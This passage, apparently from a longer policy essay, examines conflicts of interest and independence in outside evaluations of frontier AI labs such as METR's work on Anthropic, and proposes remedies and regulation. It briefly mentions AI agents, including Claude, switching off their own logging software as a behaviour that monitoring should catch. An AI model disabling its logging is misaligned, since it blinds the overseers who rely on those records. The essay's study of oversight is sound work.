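People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. Transluce, the nonprofit laboratory that founded and chairs the forum, dates the standard to December 2025 in *Governance*. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the standard long but full of gaps, and noted that almost all of its 39 references concern AI, although other fields have studied conflicts of interest for decades.

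Bak-Coleman says that no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of the conflicts in an example he invented. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, using money from their father. He gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that he would lose the job and any future invitation if his report were harsh, so he writes a kind one.

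The clearest gap concerns employment. The checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, not past jobs or possible future ones. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that one of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been talking to the company about a job. The answer on the checklist was still "No" because the evaluator did not work there yet. He also found that a former OpenAI employee had contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention that employment.

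His source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures in the assessment. METR therefore deserves credit for telling readers about a conflict that the standard did not ask about. The disclosure also suggests that this gap in the standard would be easy to close. The forum could add a question about jobs, consulting and job offers in the past four years, which evaluators could answer in a few minutes.

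The standard also forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not forbid control by competitors, whose shares in the evaluator must only be disclosed. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors in November 2026. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or whether it still owns the shares. But a competitor's stake could bias an evaluator towards harshness, which would be as misleading as leniency. On American panels that write treatment guidelines for heart disease, a member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

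Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard does not make donors disclose their stakes in AI companies and cannot address an evaluator's hope of future access. A disclosure rule could solve the first problem but would do little about the second, because the company would still choose which evaluators get access.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Gyges's essay on METR, written before Anthropic had announced the terms of its embedded team, goes further than Bak-Coleman's. Gyges argues that METR fails on independence, size, money and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges believes the same rule would require many at METR to withdraw.

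METR told the press that it had about 35 employees. Anthropic has about 5,300, roughly 150 for each person at METR, and only some of METR's staff do evaluations. Gyges points out that free tokens have a cash value and that METR's funding has links to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main donors invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and the programme's money came from Coefficient. Gyges suspects that the donors tacitly intended the money for METR but admits to having no proof.

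These objections vary in strength. METR's size limits what it can watch, but a small team with good access can still answer a well-chosen question, as METR did when it measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The tokens matter to the extent that METR would struggle without them, which depends on their replacement cost, not their resale value. The links through Coefficient are real but indirect. The objection about authority is much harder to answer. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can end the arrangement, so METR can inform the public about a danger but cannot stop it.

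METR's defenders can reply that it never claimed to be a regulator. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that evaluators ought to have formal arrangements and commitments on access, and that it did not yet have them. Anthropic's chief executive made the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Nine days after Gyges's essay appeared, Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. These points are a fair answer to the charge that METR pretends to be an auditor, but they support Gyges's conclusion that Anthropic has not submitted to anything like bank supervision.

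METR's published work is a better defence of its independence. In November, METR disputed Anthropic's view of the early warning threshold but agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. If METR had wanted only to please Anthropic, it would have left out the disagreement, and it could have exaggerated the risk if it had wanted only to look tough.

Some of Coefficient's grantees also criticise the companies. An employee of the philanthropy, then called Open Philanthropy, published about 30 examples of its staff and grantees doing so. Several grantees had graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute's 2024 safety index, and several had signed an open letter asking that AI company employees be free to warn the public about risks. At least one example was an essay criticising Anthropic's research, which is the most relevant case because Coefficient's main donors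 have invested in Anthropic.

The list shows that criticism is possible, but not that it is common. The employee who published it called it a convenience sample, six of the examples came from one person, and two were by journalists whose publication the philanthropy had never funded. It also doesn't show how many grantees kept a criticism to themselves. Thirty public criticisms would be impressive if 40 grantees had something to criticise, but worrying if 400 did. The grantees on the list took money from a philanthropy, so their frankness is weak evidence about researchers who depend directly on a laboratory.

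### What each remedy would solve

Publication rights protect editorial independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would also put a time limit on redactions, which METR's terms with Anthropic are not known to do. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help a competitor today but be nearly useless in two years. If the redactions expired then, outside scientists could check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. That would be too late to affect a release, but evaluators have more reason to be careful when they know that others will eventually check their reasoning.

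Publication rights are more useful if evaluators have specific claims to report on. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them. A company might claim, for example, that its monitoring would catch an agent that switched off its own logging software. An evaluator could then publish a useful verdict even if the company redacted most of the details. Companies may choose claims they expect evaluators to verify, so evaluators also need the right to say which important claims are missing. Apollo, one of OpenAI's assessors, warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

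A public register of credits and access would make hidden support visible. For each award, it could list the recipient, the model, the list price of any credits, the dates of access, and whether the company could review, redact or veto the results. Companies already record most of this information. To keep an unreleased model secret, they could delay the entry until the model came out. A register would let readers see that a paper with a public grant also relied on four weeks of private access, and it would let researchers compare supported and unsupported work, though it would not make anyone less dependent on a company.

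Pooled funds reduce the danger that one company will punish an evaluator by withdrawing its money. Suppose an evaluator needs $10 million a year and Anthropic pays $6 million. If Anthropic leaves, the evaluator loses 60 per cent of its income. If five companies each pay $2 million into a pool, the evaluator loses only 20 per cent when Anthropic leaves. If the pool supports many evaluators, Anthropic would also have to stop funding all of them to punish one, which would be conspicuous. The pool does not help if the evaluator concludes that the whole industry is moving too fast, because all five companies then have the same reason to be annoyed. A pool also needs a manager whom the companies can't replace, and the AI Safety Fund doesn't have one.

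A levy would remove the companies' power to withdraw funding. At 0.1 per cent of revenue, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would pay $500,000 a year, and one with $50 billion would pay $50 million, almost as much as the $56 million total of the three cash programmes. Neither could pay less after a bad report. But the government would have to decide who receives the money, and it may want its own country's laboratories to look good. An independent board with fixed terms would reduce this risk. Companies could still deny access to evaluators with secure salaries, because a levy only provides money.

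Only a legal right of access frees evaluators from needing a company's consent. If a public body chose the evaluators and the company had to admit them, they would have no reason to be lenient in the hope of being invited back. The law would still have to define which systems and records the right covered, or companies could admit evaluators and show them very little.

A company can often read an evaluator's tests as they pass through its servers, which could let it prepare a model for them or learn the results early. Technology can help with this narrower problem. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google DeepMind in which, according to the company's researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by governments.

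### What governments and the White House Accord require

Companies will need outside auditors soon, whether or not anyone has agreed on these remedies. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Illinois and the European Union have binding rules, which differ a good deal in what they give outsiders.

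| Rule | Force | What outsiders do | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Audit or evaluate, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Audit compliance; the company publishes a summary | The company |
| EU AI Act | Law | Evaluate models on the European Commission's behalf | The Commission |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Evaluate the riskiest models, and get free access after release | The company |
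| EU Digital Services Act | Law for the largest online platforms and search engines | Study platform data; audit compliance every year | Regulators approve researchers; the company hires auditors |

The White House expects minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the accord's deadline. The companies will therefore hire auditors before anyone has settled what some of the audits should check. The commitment also allows evaluators, who may measure something that no rule covers, whereas auditors check whether a company has followed a rule.

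OpenAI presented its agreements with four embedded assessors as a way of meeting the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found that claim plausible and praised the choice of assessors. But he noted that OpenAI did not mention Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access, which the agreements do not fulfil. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that publicly keeps the weaker of two promises and leaves the stronger one unmet mainly risks criticism.

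Illinois will make audits compulsory for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers won't be able to opt out, but each will commission its own audit. An auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient, as Accenture does now. California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

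The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce serious risks. It lets companies do this testing themselves and gives independent researchers no general right of access. But the European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it, and can fine a company that refuses access. This comes closest to the bank supervision that Anthropic's chief executive described, because the company can't dismiss the experts. Its value depends on how often the Commission uses this power.

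The code of practice offers outsiders more, but only from companies that sign it. Signatories agree to bring in qualified external evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for an evaluator and found none. After release, they agree to give a sufficient number of evaluators free access. They also promise not to take legal or technical retaliation against good-faith testing, and not to delay publication by more than 30 working days except in unusual cases. These commitments are close to the safe harbour academics proposed in 2024. They mostly help with released models, so they would not have given METR the internal records it needed to measure Anthropic's speed.

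The Digital Services Act shows how a stronger right of access could work. A researcher who wants a platform's private data applies to a national regulator, and must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security. A similar rule for frontier laboratories would have let the university group apply for records of how often Claude switches off logging software in real offices, and Anthropic could not have refused just because it disliked the question.

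Under the same law, a platform's auditors can't sell it other audit-related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and their fee can't depend on the result. These rules would close part of the gap that Bak-Coleman found in the evaluators' checklist. They would not cover Accenture's use of Claude Code, because Accenture is the customer there, but the AI Evaluator Forum's broader ban on significant commercial business would.

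All these rules depend on having enough qualified evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum has observed that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. If six companies have to hire auditors within weeks, and Illinois and other governments add to the demand, the same small groups may be checking several competing laboratories at once. Companies that can't find an available specialist nonprofit may turn to large consultancies, which have more staff but are more likely to have other business with the companies they examine.
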